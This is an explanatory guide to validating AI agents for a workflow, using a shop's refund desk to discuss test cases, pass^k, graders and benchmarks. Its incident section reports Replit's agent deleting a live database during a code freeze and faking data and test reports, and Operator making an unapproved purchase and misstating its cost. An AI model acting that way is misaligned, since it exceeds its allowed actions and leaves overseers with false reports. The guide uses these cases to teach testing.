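# Validating an AI model for a real workflow by measuring both its accuracy and how it fails

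## Why an accuracy score does not show whether a model is fit for a job

Validating an AI model for a workflow means gathering evidence, before the model gets real work, that it can do a particular job well enough under the supervision the organisation plans to provide. These models are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text. Many organisations now run them as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a database over many steps. An agent can pay out money or delete a file, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its output.

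Models are usually judged by an accuracy score, the share of test problems they get right. An organisation needs that score, but it also needs to know what the model does when it fails. A model that is right 90% of the time could ask for help in the other 10% of cases or send payments to the wrong people, and its score would be the same.

A hypothetical online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week, which clerks have handled until now. The shop wants a model to read each request, look up the order, apply the refund policy, and then pay the refund, refuse it, or hand the request to a clerk.

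### Benchmarks and validations

A public benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring method, which anyone can use to compare models. But validation concerns a particular use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international quality standard in defining validation as showing, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application." Someone therefore has to write down the shop's requirements first, and the designers of a benchmark cannot have done that.

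A benchmark also tests a different system from the one that will do the job. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that testing an agent means testing the model and the software around it together. A benchmark score comes from a model running in someone else's software, with someone else's instructions and tools, and it doesn't reflect any particular level of supervision. The same system might be fit to draft refunds for a clerk to approve but unfit to pay them alone, so a validation result has to specify the arrangement it covers. For example, it could state that this version, with these tools, may pay refunds up to $100 without review, and that clerks review the rest.

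Some benchmarks resemble the work of a refund desk. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, where an agent handles cancellations, returns and exchanges for customers played by a second language model. But the rules are simpler than a real shop's (each delivered order allows a single return or exchange), and the researchers refined each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible, while real customers' requests are not always that clear. The researchers also point out that a trial can pass even if the agent issued the return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the simulated shop's policy.

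*BenchBrowser* (2026) calls it a "perilous assumption" that public benchmarks are reliable stand-ins for a specific use. It introduces a search tool that takes a description of a use and retrieves matching items from more than 20 benchmarks. For the use "writing programming functions", the retrieved items were skewed heavily towards Python, and models ranked differently on different subsets of the items. A team that writes in another language would learn little from the headline score. Benchmarks are still an easy way to draw up a shortlist. For the decision itself, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released for comment in August 2026, offers organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives.

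### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One concrete piece of work used as a test, with its inputs and what is needed to judge the result | A customer writes about a cracked kettle, and the file holds the message, the order, the policy and the right result: pay $40. |
| Trial | One complete attempt by the model at one case | The model handles the kettle request once, from first message to closed ticket. |
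| Grader | The program, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded | A script checks that the payment records show one refund of $40 to the right card. |
| Abstain | To decline to give an answer or take an action because the model is unsure | The model cannot tell whether the kettle arrived cracked, so it pays nothing and states why. |
| Escalate | To pass a case to a person, whether the model or a rule around it makes the choice | A rule sends every refund above $200 to a clerk. |
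| Failure style | The pattern in how a model's failures present themselves (declined, flagged, unflagged or falsely reported as success) and how severe they are | Most of the model's wrong refunds are small and carry no warning. |
| pass@1 | The share of single trials that succeed | The model tries 100 cases once each and gets 90 right, so pass@1 is 90%. |
| pass^k | The share of cases in which all k trials succeed | The model tries the same 100 cases three times each and gets 80 of them right every time, so pass^3 is 80%. |

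Abstaining and escalating often happen together, but either can happen without the other. A model may decline a request and leave the customer with nobody to talk to, while a rule may escalate a request that the model would have handled correctly. Graders similarly need to separate what the model writes from what has happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message states that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

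Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because in customer service the same request has to be handled correctly every time. Suppose the model tries a case n times and succeeds c times. The estimate for that case is the chance that k trials picked at random from the n are all successes. This equals C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the model succeeds in four of five trials at the kettle case and k = 3, the estimate is 4/10, or 40%. Pass^k is the average of these estimates over all cases.

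The drop from pass@1 can be steep. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per trial passes three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). This assumes the same 75% chance on every case, which is rarely true. In the simulated shop, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single trials, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every case had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was higher because GPT-4o solved some cases nearly every time and others rarely. For anyone dividing work between a model and a group of clerks, that pattern is much more encouraging than the 61% alone.

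### Two systems that are both right 90% of the time

Suppose the shop tries two systems on the same 1,000 requests, and each makes 100 mistakes. System A makes 95 of its mistakes on the 120 requests where the customer paid partly with a gift card. System B's mistakes are spread evenly across all the requests.

Before the model runs, the shop can see from the order record how a customer paid. It can therefore send the 120 gift-card requests to clerks and leave the other 880 to system A, which makes 5 mistakes on them, or about 0.6%. If clerks instead take 120 requests from system B, they will remove about 12 mistakes, and the remaining 880 will still contain 88, or 10%. To leave only 5 of system B's mistakes uncaught, clerks would have to check 950 of the 1,000 requests, so only 50 would be automated. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the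 source of the contrast but not of the arithmetic.

This simplified example assumes that the clerks make no mistakes and, more importantly, that the shop knows about the gift card failures. The shop couldn't have learned about them from the 90% figure. Somebody had to examine the failures and find what they had in common. The common feature also has to be visible in advance. If system A failed whenever customers misremembered their delivery date, the failures would still have something in common, but no one could identify them until the money was gone.

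Repeated trials would give the shop a partial hint about whether a system's failures follow a pattern. If system A fails on the same cases each time, its pass^3 (the share of cases it gets right in all three trials) stays near 90%, while a system with a 10% chance of failure on every case in each trial drops to about 73%. The hint is partial because a system can also fail consistently on cases that have nothing visible in common.

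System B might still be usable if it attached a warning to most of the requests it was about to get wrong, and to few others. The warning would then serve the same purpose as the gift-card field does for system A. A count of mistakes also leaves out their size. Five mistaken refunds of $5,000 cost more than 88 of $20. NIST likewise advises that measurements account for the greater harm that some kinds of failure cause.

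### Three failures in real use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The first days went very well, and he called the product the most addictive app he had ever used. Then the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin then restored it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also reports his complaints that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a software test result. Most of this account rests on Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called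 it unacceptable.

A test could probably have caught this failure. When Lemkin tried to impose a freeze again on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds, by his account. A failure that recurs so easily should appear within a few trials on a copy of the database, if the agent is told to observe a freeze and a grader compares the data before and after. Checking the agent's reports against the records would also have exposed the false ones. Masad later announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the agent does.

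OpenAI, by contrast, measured the weakness of Operator, its web-browsing agent, before releasing it. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a run of 100 realistic prompts without safeguards, in which Operator made 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse. The other 5, including a wrong item in a food order, were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask the user before any action with outside effects, such as a purchase. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the situations that called for it.

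The following month the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and walked away from his computer. In his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he says he learned from a credit-card alert that Operator had bought some. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43, but Operator reported $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

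In OpenAI's own test, "occasionally" meant 8% of the time. If that rate carried over to shopping, a person who had Operator make one purchase a week would get an unapproved one about four times a year. That may be tolerable if the person watches the screen, but it is hard to defend if they have left the room. The 92% is also an average over 20 categories of risky action, so a buyer would want the figure for purchases alone. The missing step was to consider what the measured rate would mean for a particular use, including whether anyone would be there to catch the misses.

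New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in September 2023. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (THE CITY, 2024). Reporters from THE CITY, a local news organisation, and The Markup tested the bot in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the bot's answers indicated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in the city. The city added disclaimers and had taken the bot down by February 2026.

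The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) records the agency's claim that its bot was over 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the rate over all questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also found that the bot refused a question about business trash disposal and then answered the identical question in detail. Even if the 95% had been right, about 110 of the more than 2,200 questions users asked that July and August would have gone wrong, and you could not tell from the score whether the bot had declined to discuss trash collection or had told an employer to break the law.

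The reporters asked questions that were ordinary for a business owner, and the city employs lawyers who know the answers. Asking the bot a few dozen such questions, several times each, would very likely have exposed both the illegal advice and the inconsistency. The auditors could not tell whether the city had tried anything like this, because its record of the 2023 test was a one-page summary with too little detail.

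To catch failures like these, an organisation starts its validation with cases from its own work. It then decides what counts as success, checks its graders, sorts the failures by what a user or reviewer would see, and measures whether the model's stated uncertainty is informative. It combines those results into a joint score for accuracy and failure style, which it uses to set the point at which a person takes over. Finally, it checks that the results are stable and hold in live use, and continues these checks for as long as the system does the job.

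## Building a set of test cases from the actual work

Suppose the refund desk is larger than in the earlier examples and receives 10,000 requests a month. Before the model handles any of them, the shop wants to test it on 500 cases. It draws 400 at random from its own logs to estimate how often the model would be right in an ordinary month. It picks or builds the other 100 to cover rare requests and ones where simply paying the refund would be a mistake. The shop reports the results for the two groups separately.

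### Describing the job

Building the test cases starts with a description of what the clerks do. For a refund desk, this takes a page or two and covers the steps from opening a message to closing the ticket, the material a clerk looks at, the tools that change something (above all the payment system), the rules, and the points where a request passes to somebody else, such as the fraud team. Whoever writes it should sit beside a clerk for a day, because written policies leave things out. A clerk may know from a colleague that one batch of kettles had faulty lids, and approve those refunds without asking for a photo. If the description omits this, the model will fail the kettle cases because it wasn't told about the batch, and the shop may conclude that the model can't follow a policy.

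The shop then defines the population, meaning all the requests the result should apply to. It chooses every refund request that arrived by email or web form in the past twelve months, about 120,000. It excludes phone requests, so the test can't justify letting the model take calls. A full year includes the January returns of Christmas presents, which a sample from July would miss. The shop counts each request once, from the first message to the closed ticket, because counting messages would give extra weight to customers who write often. It keeps spam and misdirected complaints if the model will receive them.

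### Drawing the random cases

In a random draw, every request has the same chance of selection, so each kind appears about as often as in real traffic. If 12% of requests involve a payment made partly with a gift card, about 48 cases in a sample of 400 will too. If the model gets 90% of the 400 cases right, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400)).

hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, suggests a smaller number. It recommends starting with about 100 varied records and reading on until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. That is enough to learn how a system fails, but it's too few to say how often. With 100 random cases and the same 90%, the margin would be about 6 points.

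Even 400 cases say little about a subgroup. With 48 gift-card cases and a success rate near 50%, the margin is about 14 points. A shop that cares about gift cards in particular can stratify, which means splitting the requests into groups (strata) and drawing extra cases from the ones it wants to know about. It then has to weight the results back:

overall success rate = Σ wₕ × pₕ

Here wₕ is a group's share of live requests and pₕ is the success rate within it. System A from the earlier comparison succeeded on about 21% of gift-card requests and 99% of the rest. If the shop sampled 200 of each and added up the successes, it would get a success rate of about 60%. Weighting the two rates by 0.12 and 0.88 brings the figure back to 90%.

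Some of the sampled requests will be hard to turn into tests, perhaps because an attachment is missing or half of the conversation took place by phone. If the shop replaces them with easier ones, the sample will over-represent easy requests. The shop should at least record how many requests it dropped and why.

### Turning a record into a case

A log entry shows how a request ended, but a test case has to start with the order database as it was when the request arrived. If the shop copies today's database, the copy will already include the refund that a clerk paid last March, and a careful model will report that there is nothing left to refund. The clerk's notes also have to be removed, because they were written after the request arrived.

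The model also needs working copies of the tools, including a payment system that records refunds but moves no money. The shop resets all of them after each trial. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) did this in *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. Each of their 33 simulated projects has at least nine applications and an average of 166 files. They switched off web search so that other people could repeat the results. The refund desk would also switch it off, and would save a copy of the carrier's tracking page with each case because the live page will have changed by the time of the trial.

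The customer is harder to recreate, because a log holds the customer's replies to the clerk's questions, and the model being tested may ask different ones. One solution, used in *τ-bench*, is to have a second model play the customer. Here, it works from a short sheet of facts, which should also list what the customer does not know. Otherwise the simulated customer may make up an order number, and the test will count the failed lookup against the model being tested.

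Real requests also contain names, addresses and parts of card numbers. hamel.dev ranks the options for handling sensitive records. The best is to find real records that the team may inspect, for instance from customers who agree to share them. The second is to work with people who already have access, here the refund clerks. The third is redaction, and the last is synthetic data. Redaction software misses things, so a person has to check its output, and the edits must preserve the details that decide the case. If the shop changes a name in the message but not in the payment record, the mismatch will look like fraud. Dates in a record must all shift by the same amount, because the gap between delivery and complaint determines whether the customer is inside the return window.

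If nobody is allowed to use the original record, the shop can rebuild it with new text, keeping the sequence of events and the rough amounts. The rebuilt request will lose the original's odd spellings and half-remembered order numbers unless the writer deliberately puts them back.

Each case also needs a correct answer. The clerk's logged decision is a good first guess, but clerks make mistakes, and some will approve a doubtful refund to end an argument. A second clerk should decide each case without seeing the first decision, and a supervisor can settle any disagreements.

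Some test cases will still contain mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an automatic check in which a language model scores, from 1 to 10, how well a case's description, the policy and the expected behaviour fit together. In one example, a traveller asks to change a booking, asks about adding insurance, then decides to cancel and asks about the refund. The expected behaviour has to cover each of these turns. This check is practical to run on every case, but having somebody do the work from scratch is more convincing. Vidgen and colleagues gave 96 of their 480 tasks to experts who had neither written nor reviewed them, and found a minor fault in 10%. At that rate, about 50 of the refund desk's 500 cases would be faulty. Not every fault would change a verdict, but a model that is right 90% of the time would fail only about 50 cases, so there could be as many faulty cases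 as model failures.

Finally, the shop splits the cases at random. It uses 200 of the random cases and 50 of the chosen ones to adjust the model's instructions and settings. It holds out the rest, and nobody looks at them until those choices are final. Each time a team studies its results and changes something, information from those cases passes into the system, and after many rounds the score on them overstates the system's accuracy. Requests about the same order must go on the same side of the split. Holding out only some of the cases makes the estimate less precise. With 200 held-out random cases, the margin of error at 90% accuracy is about 4 points.

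### Cases where the model should ask, decline or escalate

A clerk can find the answer to most refund requests. In others, a fact is missing, the customer has misunderstood something, or the policy doesn't allow a refund. A model that always gives a confident answer will do well on a test that has few of these cases.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. No such policy existed, and a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable. The airline could easily have tested for this error with a few requests from sympathetic customers who were not eligible.

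According to *TRACE* (2026), CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, creates some of its test cases by taking an ordinary task and removing a tool, parameter or result that the assistant needs. The assistant passes if it acknowledges the gap and fails if it makes something up. Other tasks are ambiguous, and the assistant should ask the user only when it can't resolve the ambiguity itself.

Results on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to results on the altered ones. On the CAR-bench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80% of the ordinary tasks in all three trials, and GPT-5 passed 66%. On the tasks with something removed, GPT-5 did better, passing 60% to Claude Opus 4.6's 48%. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores are out of date. But a buyer who compared them only on ordinary tasks would have picked the model more likely to invent a missing result.

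A model could pass every unanswerable case by declining to answer anything, so hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (2025) recommends a roughly equal number of answerable and unanswerable questions. This conflicts with sampling at natural frequency, because far fewer than half of real refund requests are unanswerable. The refund desk therefore copies 20 of its random cases and removes one necessary fact from each copy. Because the intact originals remain among the 400, the shop can check whether the model pays when the fact is there and asks for it when it isn't. Each copy must stay on the same side of the held-out split as its original.

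Whoever writes a test case with a deliberately missing fact has to be certain that the fact is really missing. In July 2026 the team behind APEX-Agents noticed that models were gaining marks by giving several answers at once. Some tasks' instructions left the choice open, so hedging was arguably right. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes three audits of the tasks, after which each task had one right answer that a model could find in the project's files or emails. It was fair to mark hedged answers as wrong only after these audits.

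### Rare and severe cases

Some requests are so rare that a random sample will probably miss them. Suppose that in ten of 10,000 requests a month, somebody tries to redirect a large refund to a stranger's card. The chance that 400 random cases include none of these is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%. Even if the model makes no severe mistakes in those 400 cases, its true rate of severe mistakes could still be as high as about 0.75% (by a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of cases), which is 75 a month.

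The shop therefore goes looking for such cases. hamel.dev suggests searching the logs for signals that tend to accompany a failure, such as repeated attempts, unusually long conversations or a known pattern in the input. Complaints and disputed card payments are other places to look. A search of this kind finds only what somebody thought to search for, so the random cases remain necessary. Where the logs hold too few examples, the shop can write its own. The 100 chosen cases then look like this:

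| Kind of case | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 20 | The customer reports a broken lamp, but the photo file is empty. | Ask for the photo. |
| False premise | 15 | The customer asks for "the other half" of a refund that the shop has already paid in full. | Pay nothing and explain. |
| Ineligible request | 15 | The customer returns a coat after 70 days, and the policy allows 30. | Refuse and cite the rule. |
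| Broken tool | 10 | The payment system returns an error in place of the order's history. | Escalate. |
| Rare and severe | 40 | A message from a new address asks for $5,000 on a different card. | Pay nothing and escalate. |

If the shop pooled these with the random cases, the rare and severe ones would make up 8% of the test, although requests like them might make up only 0.1% of the traffic. The pooled score would be based on a mix of requests that the refund desk will never see in any month. The shop can't correct the score by weighting the cases, because it chose these by hand and doesn't know what share of the traffic each one represents. It reports them separately as counts, with one line for each kind.

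### Real records, expert-written tasks and synthetic cases

The refund desk can take its test cases from a year of logs. An organisation with a new service, or with records it isn't allowed to use, needs experts to write its cases or a language model to generate them.

| | Real records | Expert-written tasks | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High, apart from what the cleaning removes | Good on substance, often tidier or harder than a normal day | Weakest for specialised documents and unusual customers |
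| Cost | Low to obtain, but cleaning is slow | High, with days of skilled work and several reviews | Low, plus a person's time to check them |
| Privacy | Needs permission, redaction or both | Few problems if the experts invent the details | Few problems unless real records served as models |
| Leakage into training data | Low while the records stay private | High once somebody publishes the tasks | Low while the cases are new and private |

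If you just ask a model for test requests, you get generic and repetitive ones, so hamel.dev recommends first choosing the ways in which requests should vary. For refunds, these might be item type, payment method and the customer's mood. Someone writes roughly 20 combinations by hand, a model adds more, and in a separate step the model turns each combination into a message. These cases are good for exposing a failure, but they cannot show how common it is.

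Four benchmarks that try to reproduce paid work show the trade-offs in practice. For OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the tasks in *GDPval* from the work of experienced professionals. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers for *Remote Labor Index*. APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells data for training models. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had industry experts build four projects lasting several weeks each (*Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026).

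| Benchmark | Who supplied the work | Selection | What the tasks leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average | Large sectors of the US economy, then the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay | Conversation, personal data, in-house software and unwritten knowledge |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly freelancers on the Upwork platform | Categories of work that suit a standard test, then several rounds of cleaning | Contact with a client, physical work, and results that take time to appear |
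| APEX-Agents | 256 bankers, consultants, lawyers and other experts | Tasks from role-played projects, refined against current models | Web search, and colleagues who could answer a question |
| AA-Briefcase | Experts in data science, product management and strategy | Difficulties that the experts had met in their own work | The model's own earlier work on the same project |

Buying records of real work can be cheaper than commissioning new work. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for an existing project, while the projects in the final set had cost an average of $633 to produce. But only about 200 of the 550 projects they collected this way remained after cleaning. GDPval's 1,320 tasks received an average of five human reviews each, or about 6,600 in total. *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings working paper, responds to such costs by having language models write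 and grade practical exams for various occupations.

How test cases are selected affects what a score means. Mercor (2026) tried the APEX-Agents tasks on leading models and revised them in response, explaining that this approach helped to "identify cases where current models do not perform reliably". This makes for a good benchmark, because easy tasks would not distinguish between models, but a score of 24% on APEX-Agents does not imply that a model would fail 76% of a banker's ordinary tasks. For the refund desk, trying cases on a model and keeping the difficult ones would make the 400 random cases unrepresentative, though it is a reasonable way to write the 100 chosen cases.

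Leakage is hard to measure directly. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and all 91 scored tasks in AA-Briefcase are private too, while OpenAI has published 220 GDPval tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% on the public GDPval tasks and 75.8% on a version that Mercor extended with 132 tasks of its own. The score could have dropped because the public tasks leaked or because the new ones are harder, and Mercor has an interest in the first explanation because it sells such tasks. The shop's own logs are safer from leakage, provided its contract stops the model's supplier from training on them.

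Benchmark scores have risen quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best score on APEX-Agents rose from 24.0% in January 2026 to 84.2% late in the year, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The later score is on a revised set of 240 tasks, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their clearer tasks raised scores generally. Scores also depend on the set-up. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation, is 59.1%, for Qwen4 Max.

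The other two benchmarks now rank models by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads its *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1811. These ratings don't measure how much of the work a buyer could use, but the benchmarks' launch figures did. In 2025 experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's GDPval outputs to be at least as good as a professional's, and in June 2026 the best model on AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of tasks.

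### How a poor sample reveals itself

Tidy inputs are the easiest fault to spot. If every test message includes the order number and describes one problem in complete sentences, someone has cleaned the messages too much or made them up. Tidy inputs make a test easier. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, omitting details such as where to find the data. On AA-Briefcase, whose files include about 25,000 Slack messages and some realistic contradictions, the stronger models at launch passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

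Test cases that put every detail in the prompt also fail to show whether a model will look for missing information. In the revised APEX-Agents, some of the necessary details are in emails and other messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched these in 93% of its trials, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though the instructions mentioned them. At the refund desk, a model that doesn't search past messages could miss a customer's previous complaint when it answers a new one.

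Missing interruptions are harder to notice because nothing in the test looks wrong. Real customers write again halfway through to say that the parcel has turned up or that they would prefer a replacement. If the shop builds its cases only from first messages, it leaves these later ones out. AA-Briefcase comes closest to continuous work among the four benchmarks, but the model starts each task afresh, so it never has to deal in week four with a mistake it made in week one. The shop can check for missing interruptions by counting customer messages. If the average logged request has four and the average test case has one, the cases leave out the interruptions.

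The same comparison works for the case mix. The shop can compare the sample with a recent month of live requests on refund amounts, payment methods, attachments and share of refusals. It should check several of these, since a sample can match on one and differ on others. Mazeika and colleagues showed that their projects took people about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. But the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and the researchers excluded back-end programming because their platform could not easily display the results.

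Clerks can help the shop find faults in the test cases that no table would show. The shop mixes 20 finished test cases with 20 untouched requests and has a clerk guess which are the tests. If theguesses are much better than chance, the clerk can usually point to what made the test cases recognizable.

A high pass rate doesn't prove that a sample is poor. According to hamel.dev, a system that passes 100% of its tests probably isn't being challenged enough, and a 70% pass rate might be more informative. That is sensible advice for a team looking for things to fix. But if a model gets 97% of a properly drawn random sample right, the refund desk should leave that sample unchanged and use the deliberately chosen cases for harder tests.

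## Deciding what counts as success and checking the graders

The refund desk now has 500 cases and needs a verdict on every trial. The shop therefore has to define a properly handled request in terms that a program or a person can check. It also has to measure how often the grader is wrong, because grading errors affect the model's score. Two audits of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark, found faults in about half the tasks, and some models' scores rose by more than 20 points after the auditors dealt with the faults.

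### Turning "done properly" into checks

When a clerk says that a colleague handled the cracked kettle properly, the word covers several things:

| Kind of check | For the kettle | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Required end state | One refund of $40 has gone to the card that paid, and the ticket is closed. | Payment and ticket records |
| Forbidden side effects | There is no second payment, no voucher and no change to any other order. | The whole database, before and after |
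| Required disclosures | The customer knows the amount and when the money will arrive. | The messages to the customer |
| Required steps | The model looked at the photo before it paid. | The log of the model's actions |

A trial succeeds only if every check passes. Suppose the model refunds the kettle correctly but also sends $40 to a second customer. The trial fails one of the four kinds of check, so a grader that gave partial credit would score it at 75%, even though the model gave away the shop's money.

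The strict rule makes long lists of checks risky. If a case has six checks and the model passes each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it passes all six only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). The shop should leave out checks for anything it wouldn't call a failure, such as a stiff greeting, and score tone separately if it cares about tone.

When a customer returns a coat after 70 days, the model should refuse the refund, and no money should move. But a model that crashed at the first step would also leave the payment records unchanged. To confirm a refusal, the grader therefore has to look for evidence that the model refused, such as a refusal on the ticket and a message that cites the 30-day rule.

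Unless the policy prescribes a step, the checks should grade the result and allow any steps that reach it. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' actions on τ-bench with a reference solution. On the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed a record cut Claude Sonnet 4's odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by only 19%. Part of that difference arises because τ-bench grades a trial by the final state of the database. But customers would also mind if the model canceled an order twice, and wouldn't mind if it looked one up twice.

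### Choosing a grader for each check

| Grader | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the final records | Payments, order changes, ticket status | It misses what the model told the customer, and it is only as good as the answer key. |
| Person with a rubric (a written list of yes-or-no conditions) | Disclosures and reasons for a refusal | Two readers may interpret a vague condition differently. |
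| Model judge with a rubric | The same conditions over thousands of messages or long logs | Its mistakes can follow a pattern, so someone has to measure them. |
| Expert without a fixed list | Quality that nobody can write down in advance | Experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. |

A program that reads the records is the first choice for grading a refund desk, since most of what matters there is money. It costs little to run and scores the same records the same way every time, but it can still have bugs. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 software tools for running such tests and classified 16,560 user-reported problems, of which 8.3% were scoring errors. These are harder to notice than a crash, because a scoring error may only shift the average score slightly, and only 22.8% of the tools report any uncertainty in their scores.

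These bugs can also have large effects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list one scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a set of software tasks by 16%. On another benchmark, too strict a tolerance for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. The shop can catch many such bugs in an afternoon by testing the grading program on made-up outcomes. The program should pass a correct refund and reject the others: no action at all, a correct refund with a stray second one, and the right amount refunded to the wrong card.

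Records also leave out much of what people value in work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Many of the rejected solutions worked but were hard to read or ignored the project's standards. A refund is either right or wrong in a way that code often isn't, so the shop needs experts more to decide doubtful cases and check the other graders than to do everyday grading.

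Model judges are most useful when the evidence is in a long conversation. Kirgis and colleagues used one to find out which models gave in when a simulated airline customer kept asking for an exception. Their rubric had the judge, in order, find the rule that applied, check that the customer had asked for something the rule forbids and pressed the point, and check whether the model had broken the rule to satisfy them. Unrelated mistakes didn't count. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. A judge for the refund desk should see the payment records as well as the conversation, since a confident closing message can mislead it.

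### Thinkingbox: 507 business workflows

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and several universities applied strict record checks to office work on a large scale. They built a test environment called Thinkingbox and 507 cases to run in it, with about 100 in each of five domains: online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, IT support inside a bank, and IT and personnel support inside a consulting firm. They modelled the cases on private records of real support work but invented all the people and data.

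They write each case as x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where

- b₀ is the state of the company's records at the start,
- g is what the user wants,
- T is the set of tools the model may use,
- U is the simulated user, and
- C is the set of checks, which the model can't see.

In one type of retail case, a customer asks to change or refund part of an order. The model has to find the right order and item, check whether the customer is eligible, ask for any missing confirmation, and change only that record. It must also follow the company's policy, which is 945 to 3,684 words long, depending on the domain. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer and reveals certain facts only if asked. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of the records.

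The verdict on a trial is a product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each c is 1 if that check passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes V zero. The main check compares the final database with the expected one and catches wrong, missing and extra changes. In 477 of the 507 cases, this is the only check. In the other 30, a model judge also applies a rubric to the final message, for example to make sure it reveals no confidential information about a hotel. Reviewers inspected every case and confirmed that the checks rejected a model that did nothing.

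Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each case, or 10,140 trials per model. Newer models have since come out, but the differences between these four are instructive:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Cases passed all 20 times | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
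| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The researchers estimated pass^20 by raising each case's success rate to the 20th power and averaging the results. A case with 19 successes in 20 still adds a little to the average, so GPT-5.4's 30.6% is higher than its strict share of 128 in 507, or 25.2%. Claude Opus 5's 47.5% is the same as its strict share.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have similar pass@1 scores, but Claude Opus 5 handled 241 cases correctly every time, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4. On the 160 uncertain cases, its results averaged about 60%. Kimi K3 solved 476 cases at least once, more than any other model, but only 68 of them every time. It would be the strongest of the four if somebody could pick out its best attempt, but a refund desk gets only one attempt, which the customer sees.

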